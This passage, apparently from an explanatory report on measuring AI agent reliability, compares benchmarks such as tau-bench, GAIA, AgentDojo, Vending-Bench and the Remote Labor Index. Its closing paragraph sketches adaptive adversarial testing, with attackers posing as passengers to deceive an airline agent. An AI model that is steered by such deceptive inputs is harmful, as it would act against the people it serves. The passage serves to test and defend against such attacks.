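| τ-bench, airline tasks | GPT-5.5: 79.5% | Comparing reliability with capability | Only 26 tasks without known errors |
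| GAIA | Best agent in the Princeton study: 79.2%; leading systems elsewhere: about 92% | The more open end of a widening test | Grades answers, not actions |
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | Randori with GPT-5.2: 75% of tasks completed, 2 of 432 attacks successful | Changing only the harness, under attack | Only 16 tasks and a fixed set of attacks |

Long-running business simulations are better suited to testing how an agent copes with a wide job. In Vending-Bench, for example, an agent runs a vending-machine business, and its earlier decisions create some of its later problems, so nobody can list every situation in advance. But each run takes a long time, which makes large samples slow to collect. Even 100 runs without a bankruptcy would show only that the agent avoids bankruptcy at least 97 per cent of the time. Final profit is a poor measure of reliability because one lucky deal can hide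 many mistakes. Testers should also record unpaid bills, broken rules and how much the results vary between runs.

Remote-work benchmarks, such as the Remote Labor Index, use projects like those companies give to freelancers. They could help with the widening test and the comparison of specialists and generalists, because the projects come from many trades. A low score could mean that an agent lacks a skill or applies it inconsistently, so testers would need to repeat at least some projects. People also have to judge much of the work, and they may disagree.

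Neither kind of benchmark shows what happens when someone is trying to deceive the agent. That requires an adaptive adversary, which sees how the agent responds and then tries something else, as in the tool-selection test by Yeon and colleagues. An airline could test its agent the same way after hardening it, by having attackers write to it as passengers. The airline should report how many attempts the attackers made and what they knew, because an agent that survives 100 attempts by a beginner may fail on the tenth attempt by an expert.
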